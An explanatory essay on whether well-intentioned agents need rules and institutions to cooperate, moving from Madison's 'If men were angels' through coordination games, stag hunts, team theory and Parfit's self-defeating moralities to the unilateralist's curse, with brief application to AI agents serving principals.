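# Do Well-Intentioned Agents Need Institutions and Rules to Cooperate?

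## What did Madison claim, and what is in question?

Whether good people would need a government is an old question in political philosophy. James Madison, later the fourth president of the United States, gave the best-known answer: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He published it on 6 February 1788 in *The Federalist 51*, one of 85 essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the shared pseudonym Publius. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), points out that the essays were primarily political documents. The three men wanted New Yorkers to ratify the proposed Constitution.

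Madison was defending the separation of powers when he wrote the sentence. Several delegates who declined to sign the Constitution had warned that the legislature or the executive would usurp the other's authority, and its opponents, the Antifederalists, took up the warning, according to the editors' introduction to Madison's *Federalist 51* at Teaching American History. Madison replied that written boundaries between the branches would not hold by themselves. The people in each branch needed both the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore argued that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another or setting their pay, that the legislature should have two houses with different modes of election, and that the executive should have some form of veto.

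Madison admitted that designing a government this way reflected poorly on human nature, but he thought nothing reflected more poorly on it than government itself. If people were angels, he argued, they would need no government. If angels governed people, the government would need no controls, whether from outside (elections) or from inside (checks between branches). Since people govern people, a constitution has to enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself.

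Madison's argument for separated powers depends on his remark about angelic rulers, which also bears on who should check those who write rules for AI agents. His remark about angelic citizens is a step toward that argument. He gives no reasons for the remark about citizens, and seems not to have expected anyone to ask for them.

### What follows from the sentence

Madison's sentence does not prove that actual people need a government, although readers often infer from it that government is necessary because people are not angels. That inference is invalid, like concluding that a library is open because it is not on fire. A fire would close the library, but it may also be closed because today is Sunday. Similarly, people who fall short of angels might manage without a government for some other reason, or might be worse off with one.

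The conclusion requires a further premise about what imperfect people do without government. Madison gives one later in the same essay. He writes that where nothing protects the weak from the strong, even the strong are uncertain enough of their position to want a government that protects everybody. This may well be right, but it is a claim about human beings that needs evidence, and it does not depend on what angels would do.

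In *If Men Were Angels*, the libertarian economist Robert Higgs (2007) accepts everything Madison says about angels but still rejects the state. He grants that angels would need no state and that angelic rulers would need no restraint. But he argues that because many people are vicious, the worst of them will tend to capture the state and use its powers to do far more harm than they could have done without them. He concedes that a stateless society would also turn out badly, and he offers his claim that a state is worse as a conjecture. His main evidence is that states caused hundreds of millions of deaths in the twentieth century, while private groups caused nothing on that scale. That is a poor test because almost everyone in that century lived under a state, so we cannot tell from the figures what the same populations would have suffered without one. Still, his position is consistent,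 so Madison's sentence about angels does not settle whether ordinary people need a state.

One can also argue that even angels would need government. The philosopher Gregory Kavka did so in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), while *Why not anarchism?* defends the opposite view. The political scientist James R. Rogers, quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *Why Government is Not Just a ‘Necessary Evil’*, argues that people who had never fallen from grace would still not be omniscient. Some would know things that others did not, and reaching decisions together would still take time and effort, so they would have a use for a recognised person with civil authority.

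Madison's essay is about motives. He describes rival interests as a way of supplying "the defect of better motives", which suggests that by an angel he means someone whose motives have no such defect. Someone with excellent motives can still be ignorant or mistaken, or unsure what a neighbour is about to do. If angels also knew everything and agreed about everything, Madison's claim would be hard to dispute and not very interesting.

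### Where Publius doubted that good character is enough

Madison had given grounds for this doubt less than three months earlier, in *The Federalist 10*, published on 22 November 1787. There he defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a common passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the good of the whole. He wrote that removing the causes of faction would require either abolishing liberty or giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He thought the first would be worse than faction itself and the second was impossible. His reasons for thinking the second impossible are directly relevant to the case of the angels.

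Madison argues that people reason fallibly and that, as long as they are free to reason, "different opinions will be formed." He brings in self-love only after this, as something that ties people's opinions to their passions so that each influences the other. Unequal abilities then lead to unequal property, and creditors come to see public questions differently from debtors, and landowners from manufacturers. Removing self-love, as one would to imagine an angel, leaves the fallible reasoning, so a society of honest people would still disagree about religion and about how to govern itself.

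That does not prove that angels would need a state. In Madison's account, disagreement becomes dangerous when passion or interest directs it against somebody's rights, and angels might just leave their disagreements unresolved. But some disagreements have to be settled, such as where a town should put its only bridge.

Madison also says that nobody may judge his own cause because interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." Bias differs from corruption in that even an incorruptible person can lean, without noticing, towards the answer that favours her own side. The usual remedy is to let a third person decide, and this reasoning doesn't require that person to have the power to enforce the decision.

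A week after the remark about angels, Publius made a stronger-sounding one in *The Federalist 55*. Had every citizen of Athens been a Socrates, he wrote, the Athenian assembly "would still have been a mob." He was discussing the size of the House of Representatives, which would begin with 65 members. Critics thought 65 people too few to trust with so much power. Publius answered that safety does not increase in proportion to numbers. Sixty or seventy people are safer than six or seven, but six or seven hundred are not proportionally safer, and with six or seven thousand the reasoning reverses. In very large assemblies, he argued, passion overcomes reason, whatever sort of people attend.

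Here the size of the meeting causes the failure. Better members would not have solved this problem, but an institutional remedy, a limit on the number of seats, does. Socrates loses his composure in the crowd, or, as a footnote to Teaching American History's edition of Publius's *Federalist 55* explains it, even good citizens would succumb to the impulses of the mob. An angel presumably would not, so the remark does not quite apply to angels. It supports the narrower point that one cannot predict how a group will behave from the character of its individual members.

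In *Federalist No. 49*, in The Great Thinkers' edition, Publius is more hopeful about the wise. He allows that in a nation of philosophers, enlightened reason would be enough to make people revere the laws, though nobody should expect to find such a nation. The philosophers would still have laws, but reason would replace the habits and prejudices that keep ordinary people attached to them.

Publius also did not think that good institutions could make good character unnecessary. He ends No. 55 by saying that human nature has enough depravity to call for distrust but enough other qualities to justify some confidence, and that republican government presupposes those better qualities more than any other form does. Law & Liberty's *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness* concludes that the arrangement of institutions is not enough on its own.

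How far all this was Madison's own opinion depends partly on which essays he wrote. Both he and Hamilton claimed Nos. 49, 51 and 55. CSAC's editors judge from internal evidence that No. 51 is Madison's. The evidence for No. 55 is thinner. In 1963, as Jeong and Rockova recount in *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the two men's use of small words such as articles and prepositions. They assigned all 12 essays they treated as disputed to Madison, but with less confidence for No. 55, which contains few of the words that tell the two apart. The best-performing model in Jeong and Rockova's reanalysis also favours Madison. But a different statistical method, in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025), puts No. 55 in a cluster with 43 essays known to be Hamilton's.

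So the line about Socrates may not be Madison's, and he later recalled that he and Hamilton preferred not to vouch for all of each other's doctrines. But nobody disputes that he wrote No. 10. Although he thought angels would need no government, he argued there that free people with fallible minds would always disagree, even without self-interest.

### Government, institutions and agents

Some of the argument over angels is about the meaning of "government", and a few definitions help separate that part from the rest. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that structures how agents interact, such as a court, a market or a voting procedure. A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as queuing in many countries. Coercion means securing compliance by force or the threat of it. Advice is not coercion, and neither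 is a merchant's refusal to deal again with a customer who cheated him, even if the refusal greatly harms the customer.

A state is a body that claims a monopoly on legitimate coercion in a territory and has the power to keep it. Street gangs also use force, but they rarely claim a right to it, and the public authorities can usually overpower them. Madison's "government" is a state in this sense, because he gives it the task of controlling the governed. If so, he and Rogers may disagree less sharply than they seem to. A recognised person who gathers information and makes decisions for a community of the unfallen is an institution, but she becomes a state only if she can compel people who ignore her.

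The question also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions. An agent might plan a journey, compare prices and then buy the tickets. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Human agents have principals too. A lawyer's principal, for example, is the client.

A "well-intentioned" agent is one without malice or any wish to exploit others. At least four kinds of agent fit that description, and they face different problems.

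Common-goal agents all rank the possible outcomes in the same order. For example, two parents may both want exactly one of them to collect their daughter from school at three. They can still fail to collect her if each assumes that the other is going.

Benevolent agents give weight to one another's interests but also have their own. A trumpeter would prefer to practise at nine in the morning, but she waits until the afternoon so that her neighbour, who works nights, can sleep. He would still prefer that she didn't play at all, so their goodwill has reduced the conflict but not removed it.

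Conscientious agents do what they believe to be right, and their beliefs differ. For example, a brother thinks he and his sister owe it to their frail father to move him into a care home, where he will be safe. His sister thinks they owe it to him to let him stay in his own flat, as he wishes. Neither is selfish. A selfish pair might find it easier to reach a bargain, because neither would regard giving way as a betrayal of their father.

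Loyal agents each serve their own principal honestly. A house buyer's solicitor wants a low price, and the seller's solicitor wants a high one. Both may be scrupulous and honest, but that does not reduce the conflict between their clients. AI agents that act for different users are in much the same position.

One person can belong to several of these kinds at once. Madison's angels have faultless motives, so they are presumably both benevolent and conscientious. His remark about fallible reason applies most directly to conscientious people. His rule about judging one's own cause fits loyal people, who have a side to favour even when they have nothing to gain personally.

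### What goodwill changes and what it leaves alone

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us see more exactly where good intentions help. For example, two neighbours share a ditch that floods both gardens unless somebody clears it, and every morning they drive towards each other on a narrow lane. The table gives each neighbour's payoff, a number for how good an outcome is by her own standards, with the first neighbour's payoff first. For now, each cares only about her own convenience.

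| Choices | Ditch (A = clear it, B = leave it) | Lane (A = keep left, B = keep right) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First chooses A, second B | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses B, second A | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both choose B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Clearing the ditch is a prisoner's dilemma. If one neighbour clears it, the other gets 4 by leaving it and 3 by helping. If one neighbour leaves it, the other gets 1 by leaving it too and 0 by clearing it alone. Each does better by leaving the ditch whatever the other does, so both leave it and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both worked. Both leaving it is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

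The lane is a coordination problem. It has two equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right, and the drivers do equally well in either. Neither is tempted to take advantage of the other. Their only difficulty is settling on the same side.

Now suppose the neighbours are benevolent, and each adds the other's payoff to her own, multiplied by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the other clears the ditch, clearing is worth 3 + 3*w* and leaving it is worth 4. If the other leaves it, clearing is worth 4*w* and leaving it is worth 1 + *w*. Clearing is better in both cases when *w* is greater than one third. So Madison's sentence is right, at least with these numbers, because neighbours who care about each other half as much as they care about themselves will both clear the ditch without being forced to.

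The same change does not help the drivers coordinate. Even at *w* = 1, their payoffs only double, to 6 each if they match and 0 each if they do not. There are still two equilibria, and concern for the other driver gives neither of them a reason to prefer the left to the right. Each driver, however kind, still needs to know what the other will do.

The drivers need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the parish council writes privately to each driver and recommends the left, both know the recommendation, but neither knows whether the other received a letter, and a driver who doubts it has some reason to hesitate. A sign at the entrance to the lane, where each can see the other reading it, removes the doubt at every level. Keeping left is then in each driver's own interest, so hardly anyone needs a threat to do it,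 though police are still useful against drunk drivers.

A sign would not help the brother and sister, because each already knows what the other intends and thinks it wrong. Only someone whose decision both accept, perhaps a doctor or an aunt, could help them. It is an open question whether either would accept a decision they believed wronged their father.

People often use "government" to cover three claims, which these cases show should be tested separately. The first is that well-intentioned agents need shared rules, as the drivers do. The second is that they need an authority to settle disputes, as the brother and sister may. The third and most demanding is that this authority must be able to use force. A club can have rules without a judge, and two firms can accept an arbitrator who cannot compel either of them. If "government" means a state, Madison is denying only that angels would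 need an authority with force. They might still need a rule of the road and someone to decide where the bridge goes.

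## Why can agents with the same goal fail to coordinate?

The two drivers can crash even though they have a common goal, at least while they are in the lane. Of the four kinds of well-intentioned agent, those with a common goal should still find cooperation easiest, since they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to deceive each other.

Even if one side of the lane were better than the other, it would be hard to explain why the drivers coordinate. If the left side had a smoother surface, both drivers would prefer to keep left, and they probably would. Philosophers and economists have argued about the reason since the 1960s.

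### When one option is better for everyone

The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates the difficulty with football. A player can pass the ball to the left or to the right, and her teammate must start running left or right at the same moment, with no time for either to call out. If both choose left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both choose right, the chance is 11 per cent, and if they choose differently it is zero. This is a Hi-Lo game, a coordination problem in which one equilibrium is better than the other for everybody.

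Most people find such games easy and would go right, but a problem arises when a player asks for a reason to do so. Sugden imagines a coach telling both players to go right if the situation arises. The first player asks why. Going right is better only if her teammate also goes right, and if she expected him to go left, she should go left too. The coach has not given him a reason to go right either. His reason would have to be that she is going right, which is what she is trying to decide. Selfishness does not cause the problem, since the payoffs are the same whether the players want the goal for the team's sake or for a bonus.

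The philosopher Donald Regan (1980) used a game of the same form in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* to criticise act-utilitarianism. On that theory, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances, including what other people do. Regan's two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives a single value for the state of the world each outcome produces, because only the overall good counts.

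| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Since Poof didn't push, Whiff would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, so he did the best thing he could. The same is true of Poof. Both have acted rightly by the act-utilitarian standard, but the total is 4 units lower than it could have been. They would also have acted rightly if both had pushed. Regan argues that the best pattern of behaviour is always one in which everybody acts rightly by this standard, so an act-utilitarian is always permitted to play a part in it. However, everybody also acts rightly by this standard in some worse patterns.

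Several philosophers have tried to show that Whiff and Poof must push. J. L. Mackie argued that rational agents who know each other to be rational and well-meaning will choose as if they had planned together. Regan accepts that it may be obvious what they should do, but act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious, since by that theory it is also right for both to leave their buttons alone.

Regan shows that if Whiff and Poof know nothing about each other's choice and treat both possibilities as equally likely, they coordinate only by luck. In the original example, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. But suppose the outcome in which Whiff alone pushes is worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff still pushes, because pushing is worth 7.5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. Poof doesn't push, because for Poof pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 5.5.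 They end up with 5.

The symmetry principle that two agents in the same position should do the same thing keeps them from reliably getting the best outcome in another of Regan's games. The outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If Whiff and Poof do the same thing, they get at most 3. If they act at random with the same probabilities, their best average is 3.2, which they get when each pushes with a probability of 0.8. The parents who both want exactly one of them to collect their daughter from school are in a similar position.

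Regan judges acts by what actually happens, not by what Whiff could reasonably have expected, so he isn't predicting that two kind people would leave the buttons alone. Two people who could both see the table would almost certainly push. But they would be relying on more than each doing what is best given the other's choice.

One explanation is that each agent reasons alone. Sugden's footballer asks what she should do, given what she expects of her teammate. If she instead asked what the two of them should do, and then did her part, she would immediately choose "right". Sugden calls this team reasoning. Hayward argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that altruists who reason individually often do worse than those who reason as a team, and that utilitarians should recognise both individual and team reasons as fundamental.

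In Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then plays her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof has already decided for some other reason not to push, Whiff should not push either.

The first step is the harder one. Whiff's willingness to cooperate may depend on Poof's, and vice versa. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory, and Regan argues in his most technical chapters that it is neither. Even if Regan is right, Whiff still has to know whether Poof is cooperating, and he can't learn that from his own good intentions.

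### How people settle on one option

Team reasoning works for the footballers because one plan is better than the other. It does not help the drivers, who can work out that they should both keep to the same side but not which side.

Sugden retells an example by the philosopher David Gauthier, set in 1910. A woman has told a friend that her train from Leicester will reach London at five past twelve. When it is too late to get in touch, they both realise that two trains arrive at that time, one at St Pancras and the other at Marylebone. Neither minds which station they meet at. But both are likely to know that the railway into St Pancras runs more trains and carries more passengers, so each may think St Pancras is the obvious place and expect the other to think so too.

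The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported that people were good at matching each other's choices in puzzles of this kind, though he admitted his sample was unscientific. Sugden reports that controlled experiments with money at stake have since confirmed this. In one of Schelling's examples, a couple lose each other in a department store. They might both go to the lost-and-found as a joke, or each might work out where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it beforehand. Schelling argued that a clue works if both people recognize it as the one to follow, even if it gives them no other good reason to go there.

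So focal points depend on shared knowledge and habits of thought. A visitor who had never heard of either railway might have gone to Marylebone because it came first alphabetically, and caring about her friend would not have corrected the mistake.

If the friends meet at St Pancras this time, they will probably go there next time, because each remembers what happened and expects the other to remember it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on this kind of expectation in *Convention* (1969). In *David Lewis On Convention* (2020), a critic summarises Lewis's view that a convention is a regularity in behaviour that has a possible alternative and persists because of people's preferences and expectations. For example, drivers keep left because they expect others to and prefer to do so as long as others do, but they could all have kept right.

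A convention can last without anyone enforcing it, but that is not always good. If Whiff and Poof have left their buttons alone every day for years, each has excellent reason to expect the other to do so again tomorrow. Their convention is worth 6 a day, and if either tried to improve on it alone, the value would fall to 0.

### When one option is safe

In the football game, any mismatch is equally bad for both players. Often, though, one option is safe and the better one is risky. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide what to hunt without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets meat worth 4. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing. This is an assurance problem, in which each agent is willing to contribute if enough others do but cannot be sure that they will. The philosopher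 John Rawls thought that such problems gave even conscientious citizens a reason to want a coercive state.

Let *p* be the probability that one hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. If she cares only about her own catch, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is greater than 3/4.

Now suppose she cares equally about both catches and wants to maximise the total. If she hunts stag, the total is 8 when the other hunter does too and 3 when he hunts hare, for an average of 3 + 5*p*. If she hunts hare, the total is 3 when he hunts stag and 6 when he also hunts hare, for an average of 6 − 3*p*. Stag is the better choice when 8*p* is greater than 3, so *p* only needs to be greater than 3/8.

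Caring about each other therefore halves the confidence in each other that the hunters need to hunt stag, but it does not remove the worse equilibrium. When both hunt hare, the total payoff is 6, and a hunter who switches to stag alone reduces it to 3. Two perfectly unselfish hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare will therefore both hunt hare, confirming their expectations.

The hunt becomes harder to organise as the group grows. Suppose the stag escapes unless all *n* hunters take part, and each hunter thinks every other one will turn up with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all the others turn up is then *q*ⁿ⁻¹. A self-interested hunter gives up a hare worth 3 for the chance of a share worth 4, so she should join if 4*q*ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 3. A hunter who maximises the total counts the whole catch, worth 4*n*, so she should join if 4*nq*ⁿ⁻¹ is greater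 than 3. The table shows how high *q* must be for joining to be worthwhile.

| Number of hunters | Self-interested | Maximises the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 95.2% |

Goodwill makes a large difference in the group of ten. If each hunter is 75 per cent reliable, the other nine will all turn up only about once in thirteen attempts, but an unselfish hunter should still try, because success is worth 40 and her hare only 3. In a group of a hundred, even unselfish hunters should try only if they think each other more than 95 per cent reliable.

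These figures are so demanding because a single absence ruins the hunt. Regan discusses a case, suggested by the philosopher Gerald Barnes, that leaves more room for error. A thousand people live under a dictator. If at least 500 rise up at once, he will fall. If fewer do, the rebels will die for nothing. His secret police kill anyone who tries to organise a revolt. If nobody moves, each person has done the best act available, since no one could have succeeded alone.

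The philosopher Jan Narveson replied that somebody should start by running through the streets with a gun. Regan answers that this would help only if others were disposed to follow. He imagines a population in which everyone wants to do right but believes that everyone else is selfish and afraid of risk. Each person would expect to die alone if they went out, so all of them would stay home.

Much depends on such beliefs. If each of the thousand people independently rises up with a probability of 45 per cent, the chance that at least 500 do so is less than one in a thousand. At 55 per cent, it is more than 99 per cent. If people were already willing to rise if others did, something as small as a signal they could all see might be enough. Making them care more about one another might achieve much less.

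### When each agent knows something different

Agents can trust each other completely and still fail to coordinate because none of them knows everything that matters. Marschak began the economic study of this problem in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). In a 1972 book quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), he and Roy Radner defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. The members share a single payoff, but each acts on her own information. Team theory is the study of which decision rule each member should follow, where a rule specifies what she will do for each thing she might learn.

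For example, two nurses work nights on separate wards. Every night a delivery of blood arrives at the front door, and one of them has to fetch it. Fetching it benefits the patients by 10. Leaving a quiet ward harms them by 2, and leaving a busy one harms them by 8. Each ward is busy on half of all nights, independently of the other, and each nurse knows only whether her own is busy. If both go, they fetch the blood once but leave both wards uncovered.

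| What the nurses do | Average payoff per night |
|---|---|
| Each leaves it to the other | 0 |
| Both always go | 0 |
| One named nurse always goes | 5 |
| Each goes if her own ward is quiet | 5.5 |
| They telephone, and one from a quiet ward goes if there is one | 6.5 |

Both nurses care only about the patients, but without a rule their payoff could be as low as 0. The best rule they can follow without talking during the night is for each to go when her own ward is quiet. On a quarter of nights both wards are quiet and both nurses go, for a payoff of 10 − 4 = 6. On half of nights exactly one goes, for a payoff of 8. On the remaining quarter both wards are busy, neither nurse goes, and the payoff is 0. The average payoff is 5.5.

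The rule sometimes leaves the blood at the door, which looks negligent. Suppose this troubles one nurse, so she decides to go every night while her colleague keeps to the rule. The blood then always arrives, but the average falls from 5.5 to 4 because she often leaves a busy ward to fetch blood that her colleague is already fetching.

Having one named nurse always go is also an equilibrium, since neither nurse can improve on it by changing only her own behaviour. Choosing between this rule and the better one is another Hi-Lo game, but if the nurses have a few minutes together before their first shift, they can agree on a rule for every night.

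A telephone call during the shift would raise the average by 1, so it is worth making if it harms the patients by less than that. The economist Kenneth Arrow observes in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that the need to decentralise decisions rests on the assumption that passing on information uses resources. If it used none, the nurses could send everything they knew to one person and let her decide. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that share an objective but each see only part of a task.

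### Would talking beforehand be enough?

Sometimes the agents cannot talk to each other. The footballers have no time, and the people under the dictator would be killed for trying. Regan adds that agreements can be more trouble than they are worth, and that all the voters in an election, or all the people tempted to walk across a lawn, can hardly meet to make one.

He also argues that even if agents could talk without difficulty, it might not help. Suppose that Whiff and Poof agree to push and then go to their separate buttons. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it, so there are still two equilibria unless the agreement has changed what each expects of the other. It normally would, because they live among people who usually keep agreements.

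In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the legal philosopher David Hodgson argued for a stronger claim, that a society of act-utilitarians would lose the benefits of telling the truth and keeping promises even if everyone applied the principle without mistakes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out the steps of his argument.

Suppose a resident tells the truth only when doing so has the best consequences, and a stranger who knows this asks her whether there is a late train. Telling him the truth will do good only if he believes her. He will believe her only if he thinks she expects him to, but she has no reason to expect that until he has a reason to believe her. Since each one's reason depends on the other's, neither has a reason to begin with. Promises face the same difficulty, because much of the good in keeping one comes from someone having relied on it.

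Peter Singer replied that there is usually one way to tell the truth and many ways to say something false, so the truth has a better chance of guiding the listener well. One objection in the handout is that a yes-or-no question has only one false answer. Singer also thought even a slight tendency to take people at their word would be enough, because speakers and listeners could build on it. Regan asks where that tendency would come from. If nobody had ever used speech to communicate, someone who heard a shout of "Go to your left!" might reasonably think the speaker was enjoying the feeling in his throat.

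David Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these utilitarians could reason only from the premises stated in his example. Real people can also reason from other things they know. The stranger may know, for instance, that residents have answered questions about trains truthfully for years, which gives him a reason to believe this resident. She knows that he knows this, so she has a reason to tell him the truth.

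Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, objects that this begs the question. If people had only ever followed the act-utilitarian principle, and all knew this about one another, they could never have established the precedent on which Lewis relies. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks a whole society could rely on that principle alone, but much less so for people who already have a language and a habit of believing each other. In an excerpt from *Convention* reprinted in 2016, Lewis treats the use of language as a coordination problem, which suggests that truthfulness may be a convention like keeping left.

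Regan's position lies between theirs and seems the most plausible. He thinks Hodgson was wrong to say that act-utilitarians could not possibly use agreements. Each person has good reason to keep her promises if people generally keep theirs, partly because doing so helps maintain the practice, but one kept promise achieves almost nothing if people generally ignore them. Both situations can last, and good intentions do not determine which one a society is in.

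So people who share a goal can usually coordinate by talking, if they can reach each other in time and already have a practice of meaning what they say. None of them gains by lying. If one of the hunters says he will be at the stag's clearing at dawn, the other has no reason to suspect a trick, and her confidence that he will be there will probably rise well above 3/8.

When agents cannot talk in time, they need another way to coordinate. The drivers need a convention, the people under the dictator need a signal that each can see the others receive, and the nurses need a plan settled before the shift. Somebody may have to choose the side of the road or the rule for the blood, but she does not have to threaten anyone. Once they all expect one another to follow her choice, following it is the best way for each of them to get what they all want.

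A threat might not even work. Suppose the village fines hare hunters 4 units of meat and shares the meat among the other villagers. A self-interested hunter will switch to stag, because hunting hare now leaves her with −1. A hunter who cares equally about everybody's meat has no such reason to switch, since the fine only moves meat from her to her neighbours. The fine would change her mind only if she thought the other hunter minded being fined.

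## Can good intentions make an outcome worse?

Caring about each other never harmed the two hunters, though it could fail to get them the stag. In other situations, agents do worse because they mean well, and in some of these, selfish agents would have done better.

### When everyone looks after their own

Most people think a parent should protect their own child over a stranger's when the harms are similar, but should not let a stranger's child die to spare their own a bruise. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that common-sense morality largely consists of special duties like this one, including duties to friends, patients and clients. He then describes two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save either her own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

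Parfit gives no numbers, but suppose the lesser harm means two weeks in hospital and the greater harm means three. The table shows how many weeks each child spends there, listing the first parent's child first.

| | Second parent saves her own child | Second parent saves the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| First parent saves her own child | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First parent saves the other's child | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

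The first parent spares her own child two weeks in hospital by looking after it herself, whatever the second parent does. The same is true of the second. So both look after their own children, and each child spends three weeks in hospital instead of two.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the neighbours' ditch, although neither parent wants anything for herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually.

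Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives each person less well than if nobody had (definition quoted in Adams 1989). Both parents follow their theory successfully, since neither has made a mistake or given in to temptation.

The outcome is worse because each parent cares more about their own child than about the other's. If the first parent gave the other child's weeks in hospital a weight *w* relative to her own child's, she would save the other child when 3*w* > 2, or *w* > 2/3. Parfit points out that a theory which gives everyone the same aims cannot defeat itself in this way. But people who share an aim can still settle on a bad equilibrium, as Whiff and Poof did.

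Parfit thinks the two-parent case is rare but versions with many people are common. Suppose twenty fishing families share a bay with declining stocks. When a family limits its catch, its own children lose 5 units of food, but more fish survive to breed, so every family's children, including its own, gain 1 unit. If all twenty families do this, each family's children gain a net 15 units. But each family can get its own children 4 more units by fishing freely, whatever the others do. The loyal agents described in the first section, such as lawyers who put their own clients first and governments that put their own citizens first, can harm all the people they serve in the same way.

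Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases, everyone should ideally do what best achieves the aims of each, so the two parents should save each other's child. Some people will not comply, so he adds a threshold *k*, the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed. In the bay, *k* is six. With six contributors, each contributor's children gain 6 − 5 = 1, and the children in each of the other fourteen families gain 6. Parfit thinks a parent ought to contribute if she believes there will be at least *k* contributors.

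Like the stag hunters, she needs some assurance that the others will cooperate, but that isn't enough. Even if she is certain that five other families will limit their catch, her children get 5 if she fishes freely and only 1 if she doesn't. She also has to accept a norm under which she does less for her children than she could.

Parfit imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of her own children or three of the other's. Parfit admits that love may make it impossible for them to save the other's children. Both will probably save one of their own, so two children survive when six could have. He thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children this much, even though it makes the outcome worse in cases like this.

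A defender of common-sense morality could reply that it only has to guide each person individually, and that it does this. Parfit accepts a similar reply for self-interest, because that is a theory of what is rational for an individual. But he argues that on most views morality is about how we should all act, so a morality that leaves everybody's children worse off is a bad answer to that question. Someone who denies that morality has to answer it can resist his revision, but must still accept that the children spend an extra week in hospital.

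If the parents could talk to each other, they would not need a new moral theory. Parfit observes that each could promise to save the other's child on condition that the other promised the same, and that by common-sense morality each ought to make this promise because it is the best she can do for her own child. The promises will work if both parents think they should keep a promise to a stranger even at their own child's expense, but a parent who puts her child first would break hers.

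### When giving costs more than it helps

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, describes a game he calls the altruist's dilemma, in which selfish people do well and altruists do badly. A prisoner's dilemma becomes an altruist's dilemma when the benefit of contributing falls below the cost.

For example, two cousins each consider buying the other a present that costs £30 and is worth £20 to the person who gets it. If neither buys one, both break even. If both do, each loses £10. If only one does, she loses £30 and the other gains £20. Selfish cousins buy nothing, which is the best outcome for the pair. But each wants to receive a present, and if each does what the other wants, each loses £10.

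Heckathorn's own example is also about presents. The senior members of one branch of his family decided the adults were spending too much on one another, so they had each adult draw a name from a hat and buy a present only for that person.

Ordinary benevolence does not lead to this dilemma. A cousin who gives the other's gain a weight of *w* will buy the present only if 20*w* is greater than 30, so she must care about the other more than one and a half times as much as she cares about herself. An impartial cousin, who cares about both equally, would keep her money. The dilemma therefore arises for people who put others before themselves, or who follow a rule of always doing what the other person would like. People who overestimate what their presents are worth can make the same losses even if they care much less about each other.

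### When any one agent can act alone

So far, every agent has known how good each outcome would be. But agents who care only about the common good may still disagree about what would promote it, and sometimes any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that groups in this situation act too often.

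"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the team think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The scientist with the most favourable view of publishing has then decided for the whole team. If publishing was harmful, that scientist was also the most mistaken about it.

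Suppose an act would be harmful and each agent independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that none of *N* agents makes the mistake is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table shows the results when *p* is 5 per cent.

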